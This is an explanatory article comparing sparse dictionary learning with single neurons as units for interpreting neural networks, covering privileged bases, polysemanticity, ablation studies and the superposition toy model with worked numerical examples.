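# Sparse Dictionary Learning and Single Neurons as Bases for Interpreting Neural Networks

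## Neurons, directions and dictionaries

Sparse dictionary learning is a family of methods for describing the internal activity of an artificial neural network. A network passes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. The oldest approach is to study each position in the list, called a neuron, separately, by collecting the inputs that activate it most strongly and looking for what they have in common. Dictionary learning looks for combinations of neurons instead. It fits a set of combinations, called the dictionary, so that a weighted sum of only a few of them approximates the layer's output for any given input. Its advocates argue that these combinations are easier to interpret than neurons, because each tends to represent one recognisable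 thing, while a neuron often responds to several.

### Activation vectors and their axes

A layer's activation vector is the list of numbers the layer produces for one input. If the layer has 512 neurons, the vector is a point in a 512-dimensional space, and each neuron is one axis of that space. *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) formally describes a network's states as points in a vector space with one dimension per processing unit, where each unit supplies one vector of a "distinguished basis". A basis is a set of axes along which every point has exactly one set of coordinates.

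What counts as a neuron depends on the architecture. A convolutional network, a common design for recognising images, slides small filters across the picture. Each filter produces a channel, a grid of values recording how strongly the filter matched at each position. Each channel counts as one neuron, and the activation vector at a position lists the values of all the channels there. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector for each token from layer to layer. Each layer adds its output to this vector, which is called the residual stream. Each layer also contains an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes every token separately. The hidden units of the MLPs are the neurons of a language model.

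A direction is an arrow that can point any way in the space. A neuron is a direction along one axis, but most directions mix many neurons. Changing basis means choosing new axes and rewriting a vector's coordinates along them, which leaves the vector itself unchanged.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for whether a network's original axes are special. If we multiply the vector for each word by an arbitrary invertible matrix M, and apply the inverse of M to the weights that read the vector, the two changes cancel and the network computes exactly what it did before. Every coordinate now has different content, so the original coordinates had no special standing. This applies to word embeddings and the residual stream. It doesn't apply to convolutional channels and MLP hidden units, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each of them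 separately (often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero), so the changes no longer cancel. Elhage and colleagues call such a set of axes a privileged basis. It makes training more likely to line patterns up with neurons, but doesn't guarantee it. Neurons are therefore a serious alternative to dictionaries for interpreting channels and MLP units, but there was never much reason to read single coordinates of the residual stream.

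Here, a pattern is a recurring property of inputs, such as a texture, an object part or a topic. Elhage and colleagues describe a view in which each pattern *i* has its own direction W<sub>i</sub>, and the activation vector is the sum x<sub>1</sub>W<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>W<sub>2</sub> + …, where x<sub>i</sub> is the strength of pattern *i*. The strengths can be nonlinear functions of the pixels or words, as only the step from strengths to activation vector has to be linear. Dictionary learning tries to recover the directions and strengths from a large collection of activation vectors. The directions it learns are called dictionary elements, and the strengths it assigns to them are called coefficients.

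### Three patterns on three neurons

Suppose a layer has three neurons and its inputs contain three patterns, which the layer writes as follows.

| Pattern | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wheels | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Lettering | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Every pattern uses two neurons and every neuron responds to two patterns. A researcher who studied neuron 2 through its strongest inputs would find a jumble of animals and vehicles, and would call the neuron polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated patterns. Yet the layer has lost no information. If the neurons' values are a<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>2</sub> and a<sub>3</sub>, simple arithmetic recovers the amount of each pattern:

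- fur = (a<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>2</sub> − a<sub>3</sub>) / 2
- wheels = (a<sub>2</sub> + a<sub>3</sub> − a<sub>1</sub>) / 2
- lettering = (a<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>3</sub> − a<sub>2</sub>) / 2

A photograph of a dog beside a car gives the vector (1, 2, 1), and the formulas return one unit of fur, one of wheels and zero of lettering.

Mixed neurons therefore don't prove superposition, which is the storing of more patterns than a layer has neurons. Smolensky points out that *n* linearly independent patterns (none is a weighted sum of the others) need at least *n* units, and the example here has three patterns on three neurons, which is exactly the minimum. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, calls a code "trivially" distributed when it is only a rotated version of a code with one neuron per pattern. The example is not a pure rotation, because its three directions are at 60 degrees to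 one another rather than at right angles, but a change of basis still undoes the mixing.

The same three neurons could carry other kinds of code. *Sparse coding* (Foldiak and Endres, 2008) defines a local code as one in which no neuron takes part in representing more than one item. Fur would be (1, 0, 0), wheels (0, 1, 0) and lettering (0, 0, 1), like a keyboard with one key per character. Such a code is easy to read and can show several items at once, but N on-off neurons can represent only N items. In a dense distributed code, each item is a combination of activity across the whole population, with around half the neurons active on average. N on-off neurons can then distinguish 2<sup>N</sup> items, or eight items with three neurons, but the layer can hold only one item at a time. If all eight combinations had meanings, (1, 1, 0) might be fur, or it might be the overlay of the items represented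 by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). In a sparse code, a small fraction of neurons is active for each item. Foldiak and Endres consider this a favourable compromise because capacity grows quickly with the number of active neurons, while items seldom interfere.

Foldiak and Endres measure sparseness by counting active neurons. By this measure the three-neuron code is not sparse, because each pattern activates two of the three neurons. In dictionary learning, sparseness instead depends on how many dictionary elements are active. If the dictionary consists of the three pattern directions, a picture with fur alone needs only one element. Below, "sparse distributed code" means a code that spreads each pattern over several neurons but uses few dictionary elements at once. Foldiak and Endres observe that an invertible linear transformation can greatly change how sparse a code looks without changing what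 a linear readout can extract from it. They therefore suggest that one might define a code's sparseness as the highest value that any such transformation achieves. By that definition, the three-neuron code is exactly as sparse as the local one.

So a code is local or distributed only relative to a choice of axes. The three-neuron code is distributed over neurons but perfectly local over its own three directions. A realistic dictionary is only nearly local in its own coordinates, because a street scene contains many patterns and activates many elements. Each element is still supposed to have its own meaning.

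The word "distributed" also causes confusion because it can describe an object made up of several interpretable parts. Smolensky gives the example of NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English. It represents a speech sound by a combination of output units for phonetic properties such as "nasal" or "front". The sound is spread over many units, but each unit has a clear meaning. Olah calls this composition and distinguishes it from superposition, where a pattern has no unit to itself because there are more patterns than units. People who favour dictionaries and people who favour neurons can agree that single units carry meaning, but they disagree about which axes to interpret.

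The two sets of axes do differ in trained networks. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, whose main experiments tested how well people recognise what units respond to, also measured how closely dictionary elements line up with neurons in two image classifiers. For an element **d** in a layer of *p* neurons they computed

(√p − ‖**d**‖<sub>1</sub> / ‖**d**‖<sub>2</sub>) / (√p − 1),

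where ‖**d**‖<sub>1</sub> is the sum of the element's weights on the neurons, ignoring signs, and ‖**d**‖<sub>2</sub> is its ordinary length. The score is 1 for an element that lies on a single neuron and 0 for one spread evenly over all of them. The averages were 0.40 for the network ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16. To give a sense of scale, an element spread evenly over 100 neurons in a layer of 256 would score 0.40. Layers vary in width and real elements are uneven, but these elements are plainly a long way from being relabelled neurons.

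### From preferred stimuli to distributed representation

The practice of interpreting single units comes from neuroscience. Colin and colleagues trace the search for the "preferred stimulus" of individual cells in the visual cortex back to work by David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel in 1959, and note that early interpretability research on image networks took the same approach. In recordings from epilepsy patients, certain cells in the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus, each fired at pictures of one person and at no others in the set. The best known responded to the actress Jennifer Aniston. Some researchers proposed that these were concept cells, each responding to a single concept.

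Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, explain why the recordings cannot settle the matter. In a strictly local code, strong activity in one neuron indicates only one entity. The experiments showed patients only about 100 people and places, far too few to rule out other triggers. Magyar and Collins fitted a statistical model to the number of cells that had responded to none, one, two or more of the stimuli. A model in which all cells are equally selective fitted very badly. For the hippocampus, a model with two populations fitted well, with 7% of cells responding to 2.6% of stimuli and the other 93% responding to about 0.1%. A typical cell would respond to none of the pictures in a 100-picture session nine times out of ten, but it would respond to about ten of every 10,000 things, so even a cell this selective would not have only one meaning. Gale, Martin and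 Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, cite an estimate that between 50 and 150 other images would have activated the Jennifer Aniston cell.

Neuroscientists have moved towards population codes, in which information lies in the joint activity of many cells. Researchers studying artificial neural networks had a similar debate. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, compared a local scheme, which uses one unit per entity, with a distributed scheme, in which each entity is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit helps to represent many entities. Their case for the distributed scheme rested largely on generalisation. When a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, it adjusts the connections of all the units active for "chimpanzee". Many of those units are also active for "gorilla",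 so the network's predictions about gorillas change automatically. They granted that local units are more convenient for theorists, because a single unit gives a "handle" to which one can attach a name.

Smolensky (1988) rejected the hypothesis that each unit means roughly what a word means, and held that concepts are complex patterns over many units. He added that a complete and precise account of such a system will generally be possible only at the level of the units, and that any account in terms of concepts will be partial or approximate. Researchers who use dictionary learning agree that concepts are spread over units, but hope that, with the right axes, a description in terms of concepts can still be close to complete.

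According to Gale and colleagues, few researchers checked individual units because the view that networks learn distributed codes was so settled. They trained small networks on artificial data, with 500 inputs, one hidden layer and ten classes, so that they could run every training example. They counted a hidden unit as local only if its activity for all members of one class was completely separate from its activity for everything else. Usually between 0 and 10% of hidden units met this standard. When they used dropout to switch off a random 90% of units during training, the average rose from about 18 local units per network to about 74. Because they had built an easy shortcut into each class, the percentages are weak evidence about large models. The results do show that training can produce a mixture of local and distributed codes, so researchers need to measure which codes a particular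 layer uses.

### The argument for dictionaries

The case for preferring dictionary elements to neurons has five premises.

1. Neurons mix unrelated patterns.
2. The layer holds its patterns as sparse combinations of directions.
3. Sparse factorisation, the fitting of a dictionary with few active elements per input, finds those directions.
4. Each direction found stands for one pattern that people can recognise.
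5. The network uses those directions in computing its output.

If all five hold, a dictionary is a better basis than the neurons for explaining what a network does. Each can fail even when others hold. For instance, if most neurons in a layer each respond to a single pattern, a dictionary can offer little improvement over the neurons, however well it works.

The three-neuron layer satisfies the first two premises by construction, and it shows why the third needs an argument. The three neurons are already a dictionary of three elements, and they rebuild every activation vector without error. Accuracy alone therefore gives no reason to prefer the directions for fur, wheels and lettering. Their only advantage is that a picture with fur alone can be described with one direction instead of two neurons. Accepting the third premise means betting that the sparser description is also the one the network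 uses.

Elhage and colleagues considered defining a feature, their word for a pattern in the network, as a property of the input that people can understand. They were reluctant to do so because a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, might rely on chemical structure that no chemist has yet described. They instead treated a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, a definition they admit is slightly circular. If they are right that people need not be able to understand a feature, a method could find every direction correctly and still return elements that nobody can name.

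The fifth premise concerns the later layers of the network. When only fur is present in the three-neuron layer, its vector is (1, 1, 0). If neuron 2 is then set to zero, the formulas give 0.5 units of fur, −0.5 of wheels and 0.5 of lettering. This edit to one neuron changes the amounts of all three patterns, whereas removing the fur element would change only fur. But this favours the dictionary only if later layers respond to the amounts of fur, wheels and lettering. If they respond to neuron 2 itself, the neuron is the right unit for explaining the network's behaviour, even if its strongest inputs look unrelated.

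### Senses of "interpretable"

Researchers use "interpretable" for at least three properties of a unit (a neuron or a dictionary element). The first is that people can recognise the pattern it responds to. Colin and colleagues call a basis more interpretable the more reliably people can find the common visual pattern in a unit's most activating images and spot it again in new ones. The second is that a written description of the unit predicts when it will be active, which allows a language model to write and test the description. The third is that changing the unit changes the network's output. Colin and colleagues also required evidence of this causal role, which they estimated by multiplying a unit's activity by the rate at which the network's score for a class changes with that activity.

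A unit can have one of these properties without the others. The description "fur or wheels" predicts exactly when neuron 2 is active, so the neuron would score perfectly on a test of prediction, but people looking at the images that activate it would struggle to find a common pattern. A dictionary element might respond to an obvious pattern, such as lettering, that has no effect on the network's answer. Another might strongly affect the answer but match nothing that people have a word for.

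## Do single neurons respond to one pattern?

The argument for dictionaries starts from the premise that neurons mix unrelated patterns, and some do. One neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues described mixed neurons of this kind in 2020, and the AI company Anthropic (2023) cited this one in arguing that neurons are not natural units for people to study. *PURE* (2024) reports more mixed neurons in ResNets, another family of image classifiers, and separates their patterns. For each pattern, the method looks for the earlier units that drive the neuron and treats them as inputs to a separate "virtual" neuron. If cat faces and car fronts reach the neuron through different earlier units, the method splits it into two neurons that each respond to one pattern.

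Other neurons do seem to respond to one pattern. Some units in image networks are curve detectors, which respond to curved edges. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, mention these and units that detect objects, but add that most hidden units have no discernible meaning. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, tested some units that seemed to respond to one pattern by ablation, which means switching a unit off and measuring how the network's performance changes. They used AlexNet, trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of place. The images that activated one unit most strongly showed beds. Switching it off lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Switching off a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points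 and also reduced it on fountains and hot springs. In both cases, accuracy fell on the classes the unit's images suggested, so the evidence for these labels goes beyond a resemblance among images.

Language models have specialised neurons too. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) lists studies that tie single neurons, or small sets of them, to punctuation, grammatical number, emotional tone and particular programming languages. These neurons may not be typical. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a summary of the company's work on a new activation function, reports that a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis for 35% of MLP neurons. Some of the other 65% may also respond to a single pattern, but one that takes a long time to recognise.

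### Why the strongest inputs can mislead

Many labels for neurons come from maximally activating examples, the inputs on which a neuron is most active. Suppose a neuron's activation is between 5 and 10 for pictures with fur and between 2 and 5 for pictures with wheels. A dataset has 1,000 pictures with fur, 5,000 with wheels, and none with both. A researcher who looked at only the 500 pictures with the highest activations would see fur in all of them and could conclude that the neuron responds only to fur, even though five out of every six pictures that activate it show wheels.

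Automatic scoring can hide a mixture in the same way. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared the image regions where a unit is active with regions that people had labelled for about 1,200 visual concepts. The score for a unit and a concept is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. According to *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, a short companion paper, a unit counts as a detector for a concept if its score is above 0.04, and a unit that passes for several concepts keeps only the label with the highest score. A neuron that responds to both cats and cars would therefore be counted as a detector for only one of them.

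The threshold is also lenient. If the two regions have the same area, they pass when they share about 8% of it. In AlexNet trained on places, 81 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer passed as object detectors, and they covered 40 different objects. Many units evidently favour something that people can name, but we can't tell from the count whether those units also respond to something else.

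### How a nonlinearity makes axes special

A neuron that responds to several things can still be worth studying because, as de Varda and colleagues point out, it may carry more information about one of them than a random combination of neurons would. Neurons' axes could therefore be better than arbitrary ones even if single neurons don't respond to just one pattern, but only if the layer has a privileged basis, a set of axes that the architecture or the training makes special.

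Elhage and colleagues' matrix test already showed that, without a nonlinearity, the next layer can cancel any change of axes. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, write this out for a two-layer network with hidden activation vector W<sub>1</sub>x and a rotation O:

W<sub>2</sub>O<sup>−1</sup>OW<sub>1</sub>x = W<sub>2</sub>W<sub>1</sub>x

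Any neuron in such a network could therefore carry any mixture.

If we add a ReLU between the two layers, it replaces negative coordinates with zero, so its effect depends on where the axes lie. It turns the vector (5, −5) into (5, 0). If we first rotate the vector, so that coordinates (a, b) become (0.6a + 0.8b, −0.8a + 0.6b), we get (−1, −7). The ReLU turns this into (0, 0), and rotating back cannot recover the 5. A general rotation therefore changes what the network computes, even if the next layer reverses the rotation. Renumbering the neurons or multiplying one of them by a positive number doesn't, as long as the next layer makes the matching correction.

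Because a ReLU acts on each neuron separately, training can favor aligning patterns with individual neurons. When a pattern has its own neuron, the ReLU can cut off weak or negative amounts of it without affecting other patterns. No single cut-off can do this for a pattern spread over many neurons.

Brown and colleagues tested whether a network can learn to compensate for a rotation. They trained a small convolutional network to 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They then applied a random rotation just before a layer's nonlinearity, froze that layer and retrained all the later ones, repeating this layer by layer through the network. The later layers could not undo the rotations. The error rose about as much as when they replaced the trained layers with random, untrained ones.

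In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and rebuild it, with activation functions that act along directions other than the neurons. After training, the activation vectors clustered around those directions rather than the neurons. This suggests that neurons in ordinary networks are special because designers apply the nonlinearity to each one separately. The experiment isolates this cause well because Bird chose an optimiser and starting weights that favour no direction. However, it covers only small networks, and activation vectors can cluster around an axis that has no single meaning.

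The choice of nonlinearity also seems to affect how easily people can interpret neurons. With the softmax linear unit (SoLU), the share of MLP neurons for which people could quickly form a clear hypothesis rose from 35% to 60%. However, according to the summary of that work, SoLU may make patterns that were already hard to find even harder to find.

The residual stream has no obvious nonlinearity of this kind, but training might still favour some of its coordinates. Adam, a widely used optimiser, scales each weight's update separately, so its result depends on the choice of axes, unlike that of plain gradient descent. De Varda and colleagues suggest that this could matter because a coordinate that receives most of its input from a few MLP neurons may respond to the same things as those neurons.

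### Neurons against random directions

Comparisons between neurons and random directions began with Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. In AlexNet and a network that classifies handwritten digits, they collected the held-out images that most activated each unit they examined. For a random direction *v*, they collected the images with the largest value of ⟨φ(x), v⟩, the sum of the units' activities φ(x) weighted by the entries of *v*. Both sets of images looked equally coherent to them, and they concluded that meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole rather than in individual units.

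The evidence for this was weak. They judged short rows of images by eye, and some of their descriptions were loose enough to fit many digits. They described one unit as sensitive to an "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke" and one random direction as sensitive to an "upper straight stroke, or lower round stroke". They also acknowledged that such an analysis doesn't explain how a unit behaves on other inputs. A direction that mixes several patterns, with one dominant, would pass this test as easily as a neuron that responds to only one pattern.

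Bau and colleagues counted concept detectors instead of judging by eye. The layer became less interpretable as they rotated its axes step by step from the neurons towards a random basis. A rotation keeps all the information in the layer, and the published version of *Network Dissection* (2017) stresses that it destroys interpretability without affecting the layer's power to discriminate between images. This is much better evidence than Szegedy and colleagues had, because the same rule scores every direction. But the rule depends on a fixed list of concepts, so a direction for a pattern outside the list counts as uninterpretable.

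Zhou and colleagues used ablation to compare neurons with random directions. They randomly rotated a late layer of AlexNet and of ResNet18, set one of the rotated coordinates to zero, and recorded the class that lost the most accuracy. The largest of several hundred losses will often look large by chance, so a neuron's largest loss means little without this baseline. Ablating neurons caused larger losses in the worst-affected class than ablating random directions did. It also reduced overall accuracy very slightly more.

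Morcos and colleagues found that a unit's selectivity for one class was a poor guide to its importance for overall accuracy, and questioned whether studying such units was worthwhile. Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy on each class separately. For more than half of the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. These findings are compatible because a loss confined to a few of 365 classes barely changes the average. Each class also depends on several units. Removing the five most important units for a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing randomly chosen units made almost no difference.

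Training choices affect these results. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to half of the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, each unit mattered less to any one class, and fewer units qualified as concept detectors. In Gale and colleagues' small networks, however, heavy dropout produced more local units. The two groups used different networks, amounts of dropout and definitions of a selective unit, so their results may not actually conflict. Still, the difference is a reason to be careful about generalizing findings about neurons from one model to another.

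### Whether separately trained networks share axes

If neuron axes are special, two networks that start from different random weights might arrive at similar neurons. Researchers can test this without deciding what counts as one pattern. Khosla and Williams showed the same images to two networks and paired neurons across them to maximize the average correlation within pairs. When the networks differ in width, their method lets a neuron split its match among several partners. They then gradually rotated the axes of one network and repeated the matching.

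For two ResNets with different starting weights, the match was best on the original axes and fell steadily as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers. The same happened when the networks had different architectures or had learned from different sets of photographs. Khosla and Williams conclude that image networks converge on similar, though not identical, axes.

Brown and colleagues used a similar measure and drew a less favourable conclusion. They compared separately trained copies of a ResNet at widths up to 32 times the original. The match hardly changed with width and stayed far below 1, the value for identical neurons. Two untrained networks matched each other better than two trained ones did, except in the narrowest networks.

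These results are compatible, because Khosla and Williams compared neurons with rotated axes, while Brown and colleagues compared them with a perfect match and with untrained networks. Neurons can recur more often than random directions would and still differ a lot between networks. Brown and colleagues also found that neurons matched considerably better when two networks shared frozen early layers. The axes a network learns may therefore depend partly on chance differences in its early layers.

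Those tests used image networks. De Varda and colleagues applied the idea to the residual stream of 12 language models from six families, where the architecture gives the least reason to expect special axes. For each target, such as a unit in another model, they found the single coordinate that correlated with it most strongly on one set of inputs, then measured the correlation on new inputs. They repeated this after random rotations, and again after a rotation fitted to make the match as good as possible.

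When the targets were units in other language models, the average correlation was 0.27 on the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference was small, but the original axes had the higher correlation in all 12 comparisons. In another test, the target was brain activity in people reading sentences, and there the fitted rotation shows how much the correlation could have improved.

| Brain activity predicted from one coordinate | Random rotation | Original axes | Fitted rotation |
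|---|---|---|---|
| First set of sentences | 0.037 | 0.044 | 0.057 |
| Second set of sentences | 0.036 | 0.047 | 0.067 |

In both rows, the correlation for the original axes is about a third of the way from the random value to the fitted value. All the correlations are low, partly because brain scans are noisy.

For interpretable properties of language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word's meaning is, a random rotation lowered the correlation by 0.018 to 0.054 on average. The fitted rotation beat the original axes in all 12 models on every kind of target, by a larger margin than for the brain data. De Varda and colleagues call the original axes "partially canonical". Their advantage over random axes was close to zero before training and grew during it, which suggests that the advantage mostly comes from training.

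Earlier work by Khosla and others, cited by de Varda and colleagues, found that the original axes come much closer to the best possible ones in networks for vision and hearing. The case for studying neurons may therefore be stronger in image networks than in the residual stream of language models. This experiment did not test MLP neurons, and its result may not apply to them because they have their own nonlinearity. Recent work has found circuits of MLP neurons as sparse as circuits of sparse autoencoder elements. Nick Cammarata, who led the 2020 work on curve detectors, argued in 2026 that neurons are already "clean".

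### Better than random, worse than learned

Szegedy and colleagues' claim that neurons are no better than random directions has not held up as a general rule. But a neuron can track a pattern better than most random directions and still be clearly worse than the best direction. In the three-neuron example, suppose that the amounts of fur, wheels and lettering vary independently and by the same amount. Neuron 1 adds fur and lettering together, so its correlation with fur is about 0.71. At least two thirds of random directions would do worse, but the combination (a<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>2</sub> − a<sub>3</sub>) / 2 has a correlation of 1.

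De Varda and colleagues fitted their best rotation using labels for which sentences were grammatical and which words were pleasant. One rotation worked about as well for all 16 of their language tasks as a separate rotation for each, but those tasks involve only 23 quantities, and a space with hundreds of dimensions has plenty of room for 23 well-placed axes. Their result shows that better axes than the original coordinates exist for these properties, but not that dictionary learning, which has to work without labels, would find them.

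## Superposition: storing more patterns than there are neurons

Rotating a layer's axes can improve them, but a layer with 512 neurons still has only 512 axes. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store more patterns than they have neurons. If so, no choice of axes can give every pattern its own axis, and a dictionary needs more elements than the layer has neurons. Researchers call such a dictionary overcomplete.

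The idea came from work on word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), a theoretical paper, traces it to Goh in 2016 and to Arora and colleagues in 2018. Arora and colleagues studied words with several meanings, such as "bank". According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), Arora's group proved under a simple model of text that such a word's embedding is roughly a sum of one vector per meaning, weighted by how common each meaning is. They then used sparse coding to recover the separate vectors.

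### Sums of a few directions

The hypothesis assumes the linear model from the opening section, in which an activation vector is a sum of pattern directions, each scaled by the pattern's strength. It also assumes that nearly all the strengths are zero for any one input. Without this sparsity, many combinations of strengths would give the same vector, and no later layer could tell them apart. Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics, shows that one can often recover a long list of numbers from a much shorter list of measurements if most of the numbers are zero.

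A practical reason to expect networks to use sums of directions is that a neuron in the next layer starts by computing a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a pattern that lies along a direction in one step. Elhage and colleagues argue that other formats would need several layers to read and would generally be inefficient.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, separates the weak claim that some concepts have linear directions from the strong claim that all of them do. Researchers have often predicted a property from a weighted sum of activations, or changed a model's behaviour by adding one direction, which supports the weak claim. The strong claim has counterexamples, including algorithms that rely on nonlinear transformations and patterns that span several dimensions. Shi and colleagues point out that superposition among a given set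 of patterns requires only the weak claim. A dictionary meant to describe a whole layer requires something closer to the strong claim.

### Room for nearly orthogonal directions

A space with *m* dimensions has room for only *m* directions at right angles to one another, but far more if we allow small overlaps. The usual measure of overlap is cosine similarity, which is 0 for two directions at right angles and 1 for two identical ones. In 1,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.03 or -0.03, because the products of their coordinates are positive about as often as negative and mostly cancel when added.

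If we tolerate overlaps of up to 0.2, a standard bound implies that we could draw about 22,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions and expect no more than one pair to exceed this limit. In 2,000 dimensions, we could draw almost 500 million. For any fixed tolerance, the number of directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

If we measure one pattern by projecting the activation vector onto its direction, every other active pattern whose direction overlaps with it adds a small error, called interference. These errors accumulate. With 10 other patterns active at strength 1 in 1,000 dimensions, the total error is typically about 0.1. With 500 active, it is about 0.7, nearly as large as the signal. So the number of patterns active at once is limited much more tightly than the number stored. Shi and colleagues cite a theorem that shows this for a single linear map that must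 read every pattern accurately on every allowed input. The required width grows almost with the square of the number of active patterns, but only with the logarithm of the total number.

### Three patterns in two dimensions

In an example from Shi and colleagues, a layer with two dimensions stores fur, wheels and lettering along three vectors of length 1, each at 120 degrees to the others. The cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, so one unit of fur also adds −0.5 to the readings for wheels and lettering. A ReLU then replaces negative readings with zero.

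| Active patterns | Fur, wheels, lettering before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Fur | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Fur and wheels | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The readings are exact when one pattern is active. When two are active, each one's reading is 0.5 instead of 1. When all three are active, their directions cancel and the layer's vector is the same as for an empty picture, so no method could recover the patterns from it.

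This scheme works well when patterns rarely occur together. Suppose each pattern is independently present at strength 1 with probability *p*, and otherwise absent. The expected squared error, added over the three patterns, is 1.5*p*<sup>2</sup>(1 + *p*). If we instead give two patterns a dimension each and always guess the average for the third, the expected squared error is *p*(1 − *p*). Sharing dimensions gives an error about 65 times smaller if each pattern appears in 1% of pictures, but more than twice as large if each appears in half of them. The two errors are equal at *p* = 1/3.

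Interference also depends on the angles between directions. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, describes five directions arranged as a regular pentagon in two dimensions. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by about 0.31, so when two neighbours are active, each has a reading of about 1.31. A single active pattern also produces readings of about 0.31 for its neighbours, which a ReLU doesn't remove because they are positive. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading before the ReLU would remove them, but also reduce the correct reading from 1 to 0.69.

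### The toy model

These codes are designed by hand. Elhage and colleagues asked whether ordinary training would find codes like them. They generated artificial inputs *x* with *n* entries, one per pattern. Each entry was zero with probability *S*, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compressed the input to a vector *h* with *m* < *n* dimensions and then tried to rebuild it:

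h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(W<sup>T</sup>h + b)

The columns of *W* are the pattern directions W<sub>i</sub>. The network uses the same directions to write and to read, and *b* is a list of constants that can raise or lower each reading. Training minimised the loss

L = Σ I<sub>i</sub>(x<sub>i</sub> − x′<sub>i</sub>)<sup>2</sup>,

added over all inputs and patterns, where I<sub>i</sub> is the importance of pattern *i*. In a real network, a pattern is important if representing it greatly improves the output.

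Elhage and colleagues explain the results as a balance between two terms. For a version of the network without the ReLU, the loss behaves like

Σ I<sub>i</sub>(1 − ‖W<sub>i</sub>‖<sup>2</sup>)<sup>2</sup> + Σ<sub>i≠j</sub> I<sub>j</sub>(W<sub>j</sub>·W<sub>i</sub>)<sup>2</sup>.

The left-hand sum falls as the network represents more patterns. The right-hand sum penalizes interference, so storing more than *m* patterns never helps. With a ReLU and one pattern active at full strength, the interference penalty becomes I<sub>j</sub>ReLU(W<sub>j</sub>·W<sub>i</sub> + b<sub>j</sub>)<sup>2</sup>. Negative overlaps now add no penalty, and a negative b<sub>j</sub> can cancel small positive ones.

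The training results matched these predictions. One network had two dimensions for five patterns of differing importance. When every pattern was always present, it gave the two most important patterns a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four patterns as two pairs pointing in opposite directions and dropped the fifth. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. With 20 patterns and five dimensions, the less important patterns began sharing dimensions first, and the most important ones did so only at higher sparsity. Without a ReLU, the network kept the five most important patterns however sparse the data were.

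Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two patterns and a single dimension to separate the effects of sparsity and importance. We can simplify their setup by making each pattern present at strength 1 with probability *p* and absent otherwise. The network can store fur as +1 and wheels as −1, which fails only when both are present and cancel. If wheels are *I* times as important as fur, the expected loss from storing both is *p*<sup>2</sup>(1 + *I*). Storing only fur and guessing the average for wheels gives an expected loss of *Ip*(1 − *p*), while storing only wheels and guessing the average for fur gives *p*(1 − *p*). The best choice is as follows.

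| Importance of wheels relative to fur | Share the dimension if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | *p* < 1/12 | Keep fur, drop wheels |
| 1 | *p* < 1/3 | Keep either one |
| 10 | *p* < 1/12 | Keep wheels, drop fur |

A pattern therefore gets its own dimension if it is much more important than the other pattern and not too rare. Elhage and colleagues found the same three outcomes in their trained networks, with sharp changes between them.

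The toy model shows that training can produce superposition, but Elhage and colleagues built in conditions that favour it, with sparse, independent patterns that outnumber the dimensions. They wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". In this basic version, *h* also has no nonlinearity of its own, so the model resembles the residual stream more than a layer of MLP neurons. They also trained networks with a ReLU on the hidden layer and found that both mixed and single-pattern neurons could form.

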